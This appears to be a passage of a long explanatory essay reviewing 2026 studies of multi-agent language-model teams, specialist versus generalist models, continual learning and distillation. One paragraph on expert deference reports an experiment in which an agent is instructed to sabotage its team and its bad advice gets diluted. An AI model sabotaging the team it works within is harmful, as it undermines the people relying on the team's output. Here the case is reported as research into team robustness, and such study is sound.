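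In the paper's best-known result, two diverse agents matched sixteen identical ones, with 67.7% against 65.3%. But the figure for sixteen is an average over three teams, one for each model, so it includes the weakest. Someone with access to all three models would use sixteen copies of the best, which would be harder to match. Variety also does not always help. In Kim and colleagues' tests of mixed teams, centralised teams lost accuracy when a stronger model had to work with weaker ones.

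Yang, Qu and colleagues also tested personas on formal logic questions with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 mini scored 0% to 6% with the default prompt and 35% to 55% with varied personas. This is weak evidence for variety, because guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so a score near zero suggests that something was wrong with the default prompt, perhaps the answer format it led the model to use. GPT-4.1 mini, which did reasonably well without personas, gained much less from them.

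### Small specialists and one larger model

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of agents with single agents that could use all the tools directly. The team had an orchestrator with 8 billion weights, which could call on a web searcher, a coder and a file inspector. These specialists reported to the orchestrator and could not communicate with each other. One of the single agents had 8 billion weights and the other had 32 billion.

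The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the orchestrator and the single agents could reason before acting.

| Benchmark | One 8-billion agent | 8-billion team | One 32-billion agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general tasks with tools) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (questions over linked facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
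| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, the team beat a single agent of its own size on all five benchmarks. Against a larger single agent, it won on one benchmark, tied on one and lost on three. These scores do not support the claim in the paper's ICLR conference abstract that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single agents.

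The team outperformed the same-sized single agent while using fewer tokens, with under 12,000 per question compared with about 19,500. The single agent reread its whole history after every tool call, while the team's orchestrator read a short structured record of earlier steps, tool results and remaining goals. Because the team had both specialists and this record, the record may explain much of the advantage attributed to the specialists. Comparing the team with a single agent that kept the same record would have been a better test.

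Other results also suggest that the orchestrator did the reasoning, while the specialists contributed access to their different tools more than expertise. When the orchestrator could not reason before acting, the team did no better overall than the single agent. When it could, the specialists' size hardly mattered. On GAIA, an orchestrator with 8 billion weights scored 23.0% with specialists of 1.7 billion weights and 23.6% with specialists of 32 billion.

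### When one member knows more

An expert helps a team only if the other members act on what the expert knows. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this when nobody has assigned them roles. Teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds, and the team's answer was decided by a majority vote of their final answers.

One set of tasks came from psychologists' studies of human teams. In Lost at Sea, a team ranks fifteen items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and is scored on how far its ranking is from the US Coast Guard's. The researchers made one agent an expert by telling it the Coast Guard's reasons. Some teams were four copies of the same model, either Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, so the agents had identical weights and differed only in what they had read. This resembles a factory team in which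 only one copy has read the safety code.

The other tasks came from five benchmarks in science, mathematics and factual knowledge. For these the researchers combined different models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose strengths varied from question to question. They measured the shortfall as

(best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

If the best member gets 80% right and the team gets 60%, the shortfall is 25% of the best member's score. Across the five benchmarks, the shortfall ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%.

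A team can do worse than its expert member because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows and still doesn't follow the expert. Pappu and colleagues separated these causes by running the discussion twice, once without naming the expert and once after telling everyone who it was. Suppose the team scores 60% without being told and 64% when told, and the expert alone scores 80%. Then 4 points of the loss come from failing to identify the expert and 16 from failing to use what the expert knows. In the experiments, naming the expert helped only modestly, even though the researchers had tuned the prompts to make the agents defer, so most of the loss came from failing to use the expert's knowledge.

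They also tested teams in which all four members received the expert's information. If those teams had done just as badly, the cause might have been the discussion itself rather than the difference in knowledge.

The transcripts suggest that experts had so little influence because the agents tended to compromise between the expert's position and everyone else's. If the expert ranks an item first and three others rank it seventh, the average rank is 5.5. With seven others it is 6.25, so the expert's view counts for less as the team grows. Pappu and colleagues found that this kind of compromise increased with team size and was associated with worse results.

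The final vote adds to the problem, because an expert that ignored the discussion and kept its own answer would still have only one vote in four. Unless the expert persuades the others, its knowledge is lost to the team.

In earlier studies cited by Pappu and colleagues, human teams that learned which member was the expert reliably matched that person's performance, while teams without that information usually beat only their average member. The comparison with human teams relies on these published results, which come mostly from ranking tasks and problems whose solutions people can demonstrate to each other. Nobody has run human teams on the five benchmarks. Human groups also struggle when important facts are scattered among their members, and Pappu and colleagues mention a separate set of 65 such tasks on which leading models failed in similar ways.

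They also cite work by Davidson and others (2025) on a "collaboration gap", in which teams of language models failed to outperform strong individual agents. The findings on experts suggest that such a gap can arise when a team member has the right answer in the first round but discussion leads the team to a worse one.

### Deference, training and a single decision-maker

Compromise does help a team withstand sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage its team, the result hardly suffered, because the other agents diluted its bad advice just as they had diluted the expert's good advice. Pappu and colleagues suggest that models may compromise because their training rewards being agreeable. If so, different training could probably weaken the habit, but a team that deferred more readily would have to tell an expert from a confident saboteur. Better prompts look less promising, since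 most of the loss remained after the prompts were tuned.

Letting one agent decide is simpler. If the operator knows which member is best at a question, that member can answer it alone, which removes both the shortfall and the need for a discussion. This works for a question about solvents that only the chemist has to answer, but not when each member holds part of the answer. Pappu and colleagues tested such a case, in which four agents rank candidates in a student election and each knows hidden facts about a different one. An expert on one candidate can't rank all four, so somebody has to collect the facts.

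An orchestrator can do that, and the arrangement worked in the team that Żywot and colleagues built, where specialists sent back search results and calculations. Those specialists had no rival opinions for the orchestrator to weigh, so the experiment didn't test whether it would recognise the expert in a disagreement. A single decision-maker can also hold a team back, as the Reviewer did in the three-agent mathematics team, especially if it controls when the team learns that it is wrong.

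When copies share the same weights, the orchestrator often doesn't have to decide which one to trust. If a chemist agent knows more because it has a safety code in its context window, the orchestrator can read the relevant pages and judge for itself. It can't do this when the chemist's advantage comes from further training, so it has to judge the answer without the chemist's knowledge or check it against something outside the team.

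## Experiments on long coding and discovery tasks

Three studies from 2026 compared teams of identical copies with agents working alone. Each task came with a test suite or a score, and some tasks lasted days.

### Twenty functions and up to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) compared teams of language models with networks of computers, which also have to divide up work and wait for each other. Teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 wrote twenty short Python functions, each with its own tests, which together made up a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing graphics.

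Some functions formed a chain, in which an agent could write each one only after the previous one existed. In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance and gave the whole chain to one agent.

| Type of job | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Limit if the others work while one agent writes the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
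| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The last column, which assumes that every function takes equally long, is a better ceiling than the one from Amdahl's law, because the other agents could write the independent functions while one agent worked through the chain. Amdahl's law assumes that no other agent can work during that time.

On the highly parallel jobs, with all team sizes pooled, teams finished about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, significantly below the limit set by Amdahl's law. GPT-5.2 and Gemini account for most of the shortfall, and Claude's speed-ups were not significantly below the limit. Mixed jobs gained less. On the highly serial jobs, teams were on average only 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens. The law therefore correctly predicts which jobs gain most from a team, but comparing teams with its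 limit makes them look closer to the best possible speed than they were.

### Who hands out the work

In a second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organised team took longer than one agent. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced functions another agent had already written, and started on functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, all three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One described it as rounding to two decimal places and another as rounding to three. The median number of failed tests along the way was 19, compared with 4 when the program assigned the work.

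Self-organised teams also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent used tokens but finished nothing. One Claude agent reported that it was blocked thirteen rounds in a row. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens but were no faster.

Fixed assignments, however, make the team wait longer for its slowest member. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.64 seconds after the average one when the program assigned the work, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents could pick up each other's unfinished jobs. In these experiments, waiting was a much smaller problem than the conflicts.

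The results probably overstate how well the self-organised teams did. Their runs needed 91 repeats because they ran out of time, and the analysis leaves out those that still failed. But central assignment also had an advantage, because the program knew every dependency in advance. An orchestrator has to work them out, which uses tokens and can go wrong. Agents also declared their own functions complete, with no independent check at the end, so the experiment is much better evidence about speed than about quality.

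Better shared records can make self-organised teams work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes a system in which agents take jobs from a common queue and share each finding with all the others as soon as they have it. On long coding tasks, the system was up to 2.49 times as fast as the single-agent software it builds on, and up to 17.5 percentage points more accurate than the best competing system. When agents had two hours to rebuild whole programs, its test pass rate was up to 19.9 percentage points higher than that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both had the same amount of time, but a team can use many more tokens in that time.

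### Fifty web applications

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, measured quality, cost and time together. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built 50 web applications from written specifications. Browser agents then tested each application by clicking through it, and its score was the share of tests it passed. In a team, a lead agent could hand parts of the job to as many as five subagents at once. Each model ran at two reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it thinks before acting.

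| Model and effort | Score, alone | Score, team | Cost per application, alone | Cost, team | Median minutes, alone | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

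Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for the four comparisons. The true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. The other three differences, from −0.3 to +3.4 points, could easily be due to chance.

A user can improve on a single Sol agent at medium effort by paying for a team or for more thinking. The team adds 7.3 points for an extra $1.85, or 3.9 points per dollar. Maximum effort adds 11.4 points for an extra $3.60, or 3.2 points per dollar. The team is slightly better value and three times as fast, but the single agent at maximum effort produces the better application. Changing the model may be better still. One Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, about the same score as Sol's best team at less than half the price.

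At the other extreme, the Opus team at maximum effort cost thirty times as much as that single agent and scored 1.7 points higher. Most of the teams' extra cost came from rereading, because the system resends the specification and the subagent's work so far to the model at each step. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million tokens of this repeated text per application, compared with 55 million for the agent working alone.

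The two leads also organised the work differently. The Sol lead split the application among parallel subagents within minutes. The Opus lead usually wrote an agreement about how the parts would fit together, then started builders and testers in successive rounds, and its teams took longer than a single agent. A web application divides fairly naturally into a database, an interface and so on, but dividing it saves time only if the lead lets work on the parts run in parallel.

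Kim and colleagues proposed that teams tend not to help when a single agent already scores above 45%. Sol's gain fits poorly with this threshold, because its single agent scored far higher. The two scores aren't quite comparable, since one counts whole tasks and the other counts tests within a task. Sol's team also had two and a half times as much money as the single agent.

### Agents that share what they find

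Some jobs are hard to divide in advance because nobody knows what the solution will look like. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave such jobs to identical agents with no roles and no orchestrator. The agents recorded their results, failures and code in a shared directory. Each had to begin with a different approach. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it was supposed to keep one variation of its own.

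One set of tasks was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small grid games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and clear six to ten levels. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fails at most of the games, although newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve them easily. They counted a game as solved by a group if any member cleared every level.

| Agents | Games solved, working separately | Games solved, communicating | Separate agents needed to match the team |
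|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A communicating team thus did as well as at least four times as many separate agents. The team used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of separate agents. But enough separate agents to match its success rate used 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five.

These averages cover 25 games, only four of which the teams of five ever solved. Most of the gain came from two games. The success rate for five agents rose from zero to 65% on LP85 and from 40% to 100% on FT09.

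The figure of 33 is also less reliable than it looks. On each of the other two games, apparently only one of 64 solo attempts succeeded. A random draw of 33 of those attempts has a 52% chance of including the successful one, while the teams' success rates on these games were 15% and 20%. This is how the separate agents match the team's average without ever solving LP85. One more solo success on either game would have lowered the number of agents needed to 26, and one fewer would have raised it to 64.

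Teams also had an advantage in a packing problem, where agents wrote a program to fit irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. Twenty teams of three and sixty single agents each had three hours, so both sides used up to 180 agent-hours. The best team's program filled an average of 94.5% of the rectangle, compared with 88.3% for the best single agent's and 89.4% for the previous record.

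Three agents contributed to that result in turn. The first suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most filled squares, but its version was slow and barely raised the score. The second rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading the code, and made a more thorough search fast enough to finish within the time limit. The third counted the walls of the box as filled squares, which favoured pieces that fit snugly into corners.

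In another task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to make the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the smallest known human-written program. The team members all adopted one agent's compact design within ten minutes and then improved different parts of it. Later, an agent whose 1,993-byte version was behind the leader's 1,970 combined it with another agent's method for scoring the digits and got 1,959.

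Park and colleagues report the best packing run of each kind, so their results are weak evidence of how a typical team performs. When teams of four had up to 72 hours, the better of two Sonnet runs filled 91.0%, less than the best three-hour team did.

### One agent with the whole budget

Separate agents are a poor proxy for the single generalist that Byrnes preferred. Each starts from scratch and repeats much of the others' work, whereas one agent working for as long as the whole team combined could build on everything it had found.

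Park and colleagues tested that arrangement directly on only two games, LP85 and SB26, which they chose because teams had done well on them. The single agent had five times the usual number of actions, the same total as a team of five. It never finished SB26, which the team finished in 15% of its attempts. On LP85, its success rate peaked at 10%, while the team finished the whole game in 65% of its attempts.

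Running times allow a rough version of the same comparison on the other tasks. Twelve single Sonnet agents could work on the packing problem for up to 72 hours each, and the best filled 89.1%. The best team of three did far better in three hours, or nine agent-hours. In the digit task, the team beat the human record of 2,461 bytes after about 20 hours, or 80 agent-hours, while no single agent had matched it after 96 hours. These comparisons count hours instead of tokens, and the packing result is the best of twenty teams. Even so, a lack of time doesn't seem to have held the single agents back.

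The mathematical model in the paper does not explain why a long single run should lose. Suppose a job needs two discoveries, and that one agent would take one hour over the first and five over the second, while another would take five and one. Working separately, each needs six hours. If they share their discoveries, they need two. In general, if agent i takes time X_ij over discovery j, the first separate agent to finish and the team take

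T_separate = min_i Σ_j X_ij and T_team = Σ_j min_i X_ij

so the team is never slower in this model. If every agent makes discoveries at a constant average rate λ, a team of k makes m of them in an average of m/(kλ) hours. But k agents working for that long use m/λ agent-hours, which is exactly what a single agent would need. The model therefore gives a team an advantage in calendar time over one agent and none in total work.

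The single agents may have lost because they got stuck. Under the model, an agent that has failed for fifty hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as it was in the first, but the packing scores levelled off. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, call this settling into an "idea basin", a single line of reasoning that an agent doesn't leave. On 23 very hard mathematics problems, independent agents using GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in phases of exploring and checking solved 78%.

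If this is the cause, one copy might escape by restarting with its notes and an instruction to try something different. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the instruction to keep approaches distinct was part of the prompt about communication, so the single agents presumably didn't have it. Some of the team's advantage may come from that instruction rather than from having several agents.

### When communication stopped helping

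The team's advantage on the two games disappeared when the budget was small. When five agents shared the number of actions one agent usually gets, they never got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26, and a single agent with the same total did better. Separate agents led across all 25 games until each had used about 400,000 output tokens, and they led in the digit task for the first hour. A team needs enough budget for each member to explore on its own before the members have much worth sharing.

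Teams also lost their lead where agents could not tell how well they were doing. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and its official tests run only after the agents have finished. One agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, a team of two solved 60.7%, and at least one of two agents working separately solved 62.4%. The last two figures differ by only one or two tasks, and the comparison favours the separate agents, since a user with two answers would still have to find out which one was right. But communication clearly helped much less here than it did on the games.

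In one of these tasks, the check available to the agents confirmed that people could subscribe to a mailing list but didn't test whether they received messages. An agent can't tell from such a check whether another agent's half-finished solution is worth copying, whereas in the packing problem it could look at the score. Park and colleagues suggest that the lack of a score also explains why the teams that Pappu and colleagues studied diluted their experts' advice, because no member could see that the expert's answer was better.

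*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) supports this with results on mathematics and physics problems. Its teams learned how to organise their discussions from a few practice problems, then averaged 66.7% on five benchmarks. Their strongest member scored 48.8% alone, and 58.7% with as much computation as the team. Across eight benchmarks, the gain over the strongest member was larger where teams were better at recognising correct reasoning once a member had produced it (rank correlation of 0.90).

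### Generalists with different experience

In the teams that Park and colleagues ran, the gains came from communication among generalists. Every agent began with the same weights, tools and instructions. The agents came to differ only in what they had tried, and they passed on much of that experience through the shared directory. They concentrated on different parts of the digit program for a while, but any agent could take over another's part, as one did when it borrowed another's scoring method.

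Telling copies to specialise may add little. When Anthropic had swarms of coding agents build games for twelve hours, prompts that prescribed types of team or put one agent in charge made little difference to the results. Training the copies differently might help more. But in the digit task, nobody had trained one agent in data compression and another in image recognition, so the experiment can't show whether such a team would have found a smaller program.

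## Training experiments: specialist models, learning in sequence and merging

Byrnes expected a single AGI to plan the factory better if it learned chemical engineering, accounting and automation one after another. This works only if it remembers chemical engineering after studying accounting. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, and researchers have measured how much they lose and what prevents it. Other experiments compare models trained on one field with models trained on many. These test learned specialisation more directly than experiments on teams of identical copies with different job titles.

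### Why learning one field can damage another

A network stores all its skills in the same weights. When engineers train it on accounting, they adjust the weights to reduce its accounting errors, and the accounting examples contain no information about how those changes affect its skill at chemistry.

A model with two weights can show the problem. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose chemistry consists of one question, with inputs 1 and 1, whose right answer is 2. Accounting consists of one question, with inputs 1 and 0, whose right answer is 3. A model that has learned chemistry might have both weights at 1. Training it on accounting then raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is 0. The accounting answer is now right, but the chemistry answer has gone from 2 to 4.

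The model had enough capacity for both fields, since weights of 3 and −1 give correct answers to both questions. Training on accounting alone never produces those weights. The three main remedies each affect this small model differently.

| Training | Weights afterwards | Chemistry answer (should be 2) | Accounting answer (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry only | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then accounting, with no remedy | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
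| Then accounting, with chemistry examples mixed in | 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Then accounting, with a limit on how far weights move | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Then accounting, with an add-on | 1 and 1, plus 2 on the first weight for accounting | 2 | 3 |

Mixing in old examples, which researchers call replay, works well here, but engineers have to keep the old data and repeat more of it with each new field.

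Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, instead slowed down learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. A simple version of this idea minimises

L(w) + Σ b_i·(w_i − v_i)²

where L(w) is the error in the new field, w_i is the current value of weight i, v_i is its value before the new training, and b_i is how much the old field depends on it. With a squared error and b_i = 1, the first weight in the example stops at 2, and both answers are wrong by 1. The model forgets less and also learns less. A large network is more likely to have weights that the old field hardly uses. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, and several Atari games, one after another.

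An add-on is a small extra set of weights trained for the new field while the original weights stay frozen, so switching it off restores the old skill exactly. However, the system needs a way to choose the right add-on for each question, and a question about the tax treatment of a solvent might need two add-ons that nobody has trained together.

These remedies were still weak a decade ago. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks with methods designed to prevent forgetting did significantly worse than a network trained on all the data at once. Language models also forget. In *Neurons Are All You Need* (2026), fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5's score on a mathematics test by about 9 percentage points, and the much older GPT-2's score on a test of predicting the last word of a passage by about 5 points. If every new field lowered earlier scores that much,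 a system that learned twelve in turn could finish with serious gaps in the early ones.

### Learning one domain after another

The most detailed test of learning in sequence is *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on worked examples from many fields, then gave it five rounds of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

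Each round used a different kind of checker. A second model, trained on people's choices between answers, scored the first round. Fixed rules checked whether answers in the second round obeyed exact instructions, such as a word limit. The third round compared mathematical answers with the correct ones, the fourth ran programs on test cases, and the fifth compared software repairs with those that human programmers had made. The table shows the scores after each round.

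| After training on | Answers people prefer (ArenaHard) | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Contest programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Exact instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
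| Contest programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

The only severe loss came when training on human preferences cut the model's score for following exact instructions by more than 20 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two goals, since an answer that people like may break a strict rule, and many of the training prompts resembled those in the test. The next round of training more than reversed the loss, and forgetting was slight after that. The mathematics score fell by 1.8 points over the two rounds that followed the mathematics training, and the contest programming score fell by 0.4. The model finished well above its starting score in all five domains.

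Training in one skill also sometimes improved another. The preference round contained no programming problems, yet it raised the contest programming score by 10.5 points. Wang and colleagues think this is because the model learned to write less repetitive answers, which left more of its token limit for reasoning. A specialist trained only on programming would have missed this benefit or needed another way to get it.

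They give several reasons why reinforcement learning should cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on worked examples. The model practises on its own answers, so old habits keep appearing and survive if they still earn a reward. Training rewards a good result and doesn't require particular wording. Rewards in different domains also overlap, because clear and accurate answers are useful in all of them. The scores fit these explanations but can't show how much each contributes.

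The order of training mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the model to follow exact instructions before training it on human preferences, the results were much worse. When they left mathematics problems in the preference round, the mathematics score fell by 2%. Later at NVIDIA, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used better worked examples and harder tasks for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. They found that the best order had changed, and taught exact instructions first. A system that learned a dozen fields in turn might therefore need someone, or the system itself, to work out a new order each time.

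### Training specialists apart and combining them

Engineers can also train copies of a model on different fields at the same time and then combine them, most simply by averaging their weights. In the two-weight example, averaging a chemistry model with weights 1 and 1 and an accounting model with weights 3 and 1 gives a model with weights 2 and 1, which gets both questions wrong. Averaging works better in large networks whose specialists started from the same model, but it can still lose some of what each has learned.

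Distillation combines specialists by having one model, the student, learn to imitate others, its teachers. Several recent recipes use on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from answers that it wrote itself. It answers a chemistry question, and the chemistry teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token of that answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues give each token the score

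a_t = log P_teacher(y_t) − log P_student(y_t)

where y_t is the token at position t, and both probabilities take into account the question and the answer so far. If the teacher would have chosen the token with a probability of 60% and the student with 30%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the figures are 10% and 40%, the score is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. Reinforcement learning usually gives a single score to a whole answer, so distillation provides far more detailed feedback.

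Yang, Liu and colleagues used distillation to reverse forgetting. They had chosen the order of training carefully, but the model's scores in some domains still drifted down as they added others. They picked three teachers from versions of the model saved during training. The version from before any reinforcement learning was the best at mathematics, so it became the mathematics teacher. On one competition test, distillation raised the model's score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 training steps, matching the teacher's. With reinforcement learning instead, the score reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

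They also compared distillation with reinforcement learning from human preferences, starting from the same saved version.

| Training | Steps | Hard requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Human preferences | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Human preferences | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation is about three times as fast when another copy already has the skill, but the 52 steps cover only the transfer. The teacher for human preferences had itself gone through that kind of reinforcement learning, so the slower training still had to happen first.

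Other developers routinely train separate specialists as a stage in building a model. According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni, among others, trained experts in different domains and distilled them into one generalist. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a similar process, but with on-policy distillation in place of the stage in which its earlier model practised all the domains together. It trained each specialist by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own domain. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, so that a single model could offer both short and long deliberation.

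In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers first trained a generalist, then made twelve specialists from it in parallel, including one for coding and one for office work. They distilled all twelve into the model they released. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) combines merging with distillation. Its developers merged the weights of five specialists in tasks involving images to give the student a good starting point, then used the same five as its teachers.

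| Recipe | What the developers did, in order |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuned one model, then trained it in five domains in turn |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues | Fine-tuned one model, trained it in some domains, distilled three saved versions into it, then trained it in more domains |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Trained specialists separately, then distilled them into one model |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Trained a generalist, made twelve specialists from it, then distilled them into one model |
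| *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* | Trained five specialists, merged their weights, then distilled them into the merged model |

Copies of one AI are well suited to merging and token-by-token distillation because their weights correspond and they divide text into the same tokens. The five image specialists had this advantage, since they all came from the same model. Each was the best of the five in its own domain. The two strongest overall, one for reading text in images and one for operating computer screens, started from versions already fine-tuned on several domains, while the other three were fine-tuned only on their own. The domains differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern suggests that a specialist benefits from broader training first.

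### Do specialists beat generalists?

There is little reason to build a team of specialists unless each knows its own field better than a generalist does. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the general model Llama-3.1-8B with two science models built on the same base, one for physics and one for chemistry. The general model did better in every area of science, and its lead was largest in physics and chemistry. The few questions that only a specialist got right were spread fairly evenly across all the sciences. Specialists also usually did no better in their own fields than a general model of a different design.

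This is good evidence that a label such as "chemistry model" doesn't guarantee more skill in chemistry, but weaker evidence about specialising in general. The sample was small, and the physics model is really an assistant for cosmologists. The general Llama had also received broad training from its developer to follow instructions and answer questions, while the specialists started from the raw version, so the experiment compares broad further training with narrow further training. A better test would give one copy of the finished generalist extra training in chemistry.

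Marjanović and colleagues also pooled up to 23 models and combined them by choosing one to answer, by voting, or by having another model judge the answers. Larger pools more often contained at least one model that was right, but adding models nearly always lowered the result relative to the best single member. A team of specialists faces the same problem of recognising which member's answer to trust.

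Wang and colleagues report that a generalist model narrowly beat larger specialists. Their 14-billion-weight model repaired 43.1% of software faults, compared with 42.2% for DeepSWE-32B, which has more than twice as many weights and was trained specifically for software repair. But the generalist had just finished a round of training in software repair, and the two models were built from different starting models and trained on different data.

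A closer comparison concerns models that reason at length before they answer. Some developers had decided that one model couldn't both do this and give good quick answers. Qwen3's developers released it as one model for both and later split it in two, and OpenAI's GPT-5 at first sent requests to one of two models. Wang and colleagues trained one 8-billion-weight model to do both and another to do only the long reasoning, using the same reasoning examples for both. At the end of training, the generalist was only slightly behind the specialist in reasoning tasks, by 1.3 points in both software repair and mathematics and by 0.3 in contest programming. It was 6.5 points ahead in following exact instructions, and most of that lead came from its quick-answer mode.

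The clearest gain from learned specialisation comes from a small study of vision. Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, started with identical copies of a network and trained them on six sets of images: aerial photographs, street scenes, faces, flowers and two kinds of robot at work. The networks saw 30% of each image and predicted the features of the hidden patches. A prediction counted as a hit if the true patch was among the five closest matches in the image.

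| Arrangement | Share of hits |
|---|---|
| One generalist, trained on all the images | 0.653 |
| Four copies, each trained on a random quarter, best copy for each image | 0.650 |
| Four specialists, best one for each image | 0.678 |
| The same four specialists, worst one for each image | 0.535 |

The specialists score 2.5 points higher than the generalist when every image goes to the right specialist, and nearly 12 points lower when every image goes to the worst one. If every mistake sent an image to the worst specialist, the system would have to choose correctly about 83% of the time to equal the generalist. In one version of the experiment, the copies chose their own helpers and agreed on the best specialist for 98% of the images. However, the six kinds of picture are very different and so easy to tell apart, while the questions in a factory plan often cross fields.

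Davtyan and colleagues conclude that specialisation caused the gain, because four copies trained on random quarters of the data did no better than one. That comparison shows that having four copies is not enough to produce the gain. But the four specialists together had four times as many weights as the generalist, and a single generalist of that total size might have done as well.

Specialising didn't prevent forgetting either. Before this training, the original network scored 0.663 on a set of everyday pictures it had learned from earlier. Afterwards the generalist scored 0.636, and the specialists scored 0.631 to 0.634 when one copy handled each image alone. Copies that had learned to use each other's internal calculations lost the least, scoring 0.642. On the six new sets of images, using an expert copy's internal calculations raised a randomly chosen copy's score from 0.618 to 0.653,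 the same as the generalist's.

### Robots in a hundred household tasks

Specialists had a much larger lead in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which tests simulated robots on 100 household jobs, such as putting away shoes or cooking hot dogs. One model trained on all the jobs succeeded in 27.2% of 1,000 attempts. A set of models trained on different groups of jobs succeeded in 40.6%. Only one model worked at a time, so there was no coordination overhead.

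The developers warn that the 13-point gap combines several causes. They used earlier test results to pick a saved model and control settings for each job. If several equally broad models happened to have different strengths, picking the best one for each job would raise the score without any specialisation. The bank also had more weights and more training, and on the first fifty jobs it used 25 saved models where the generalist used one. The developers suggest matching the number of weights and the amount of computation, which would make the test fairer.

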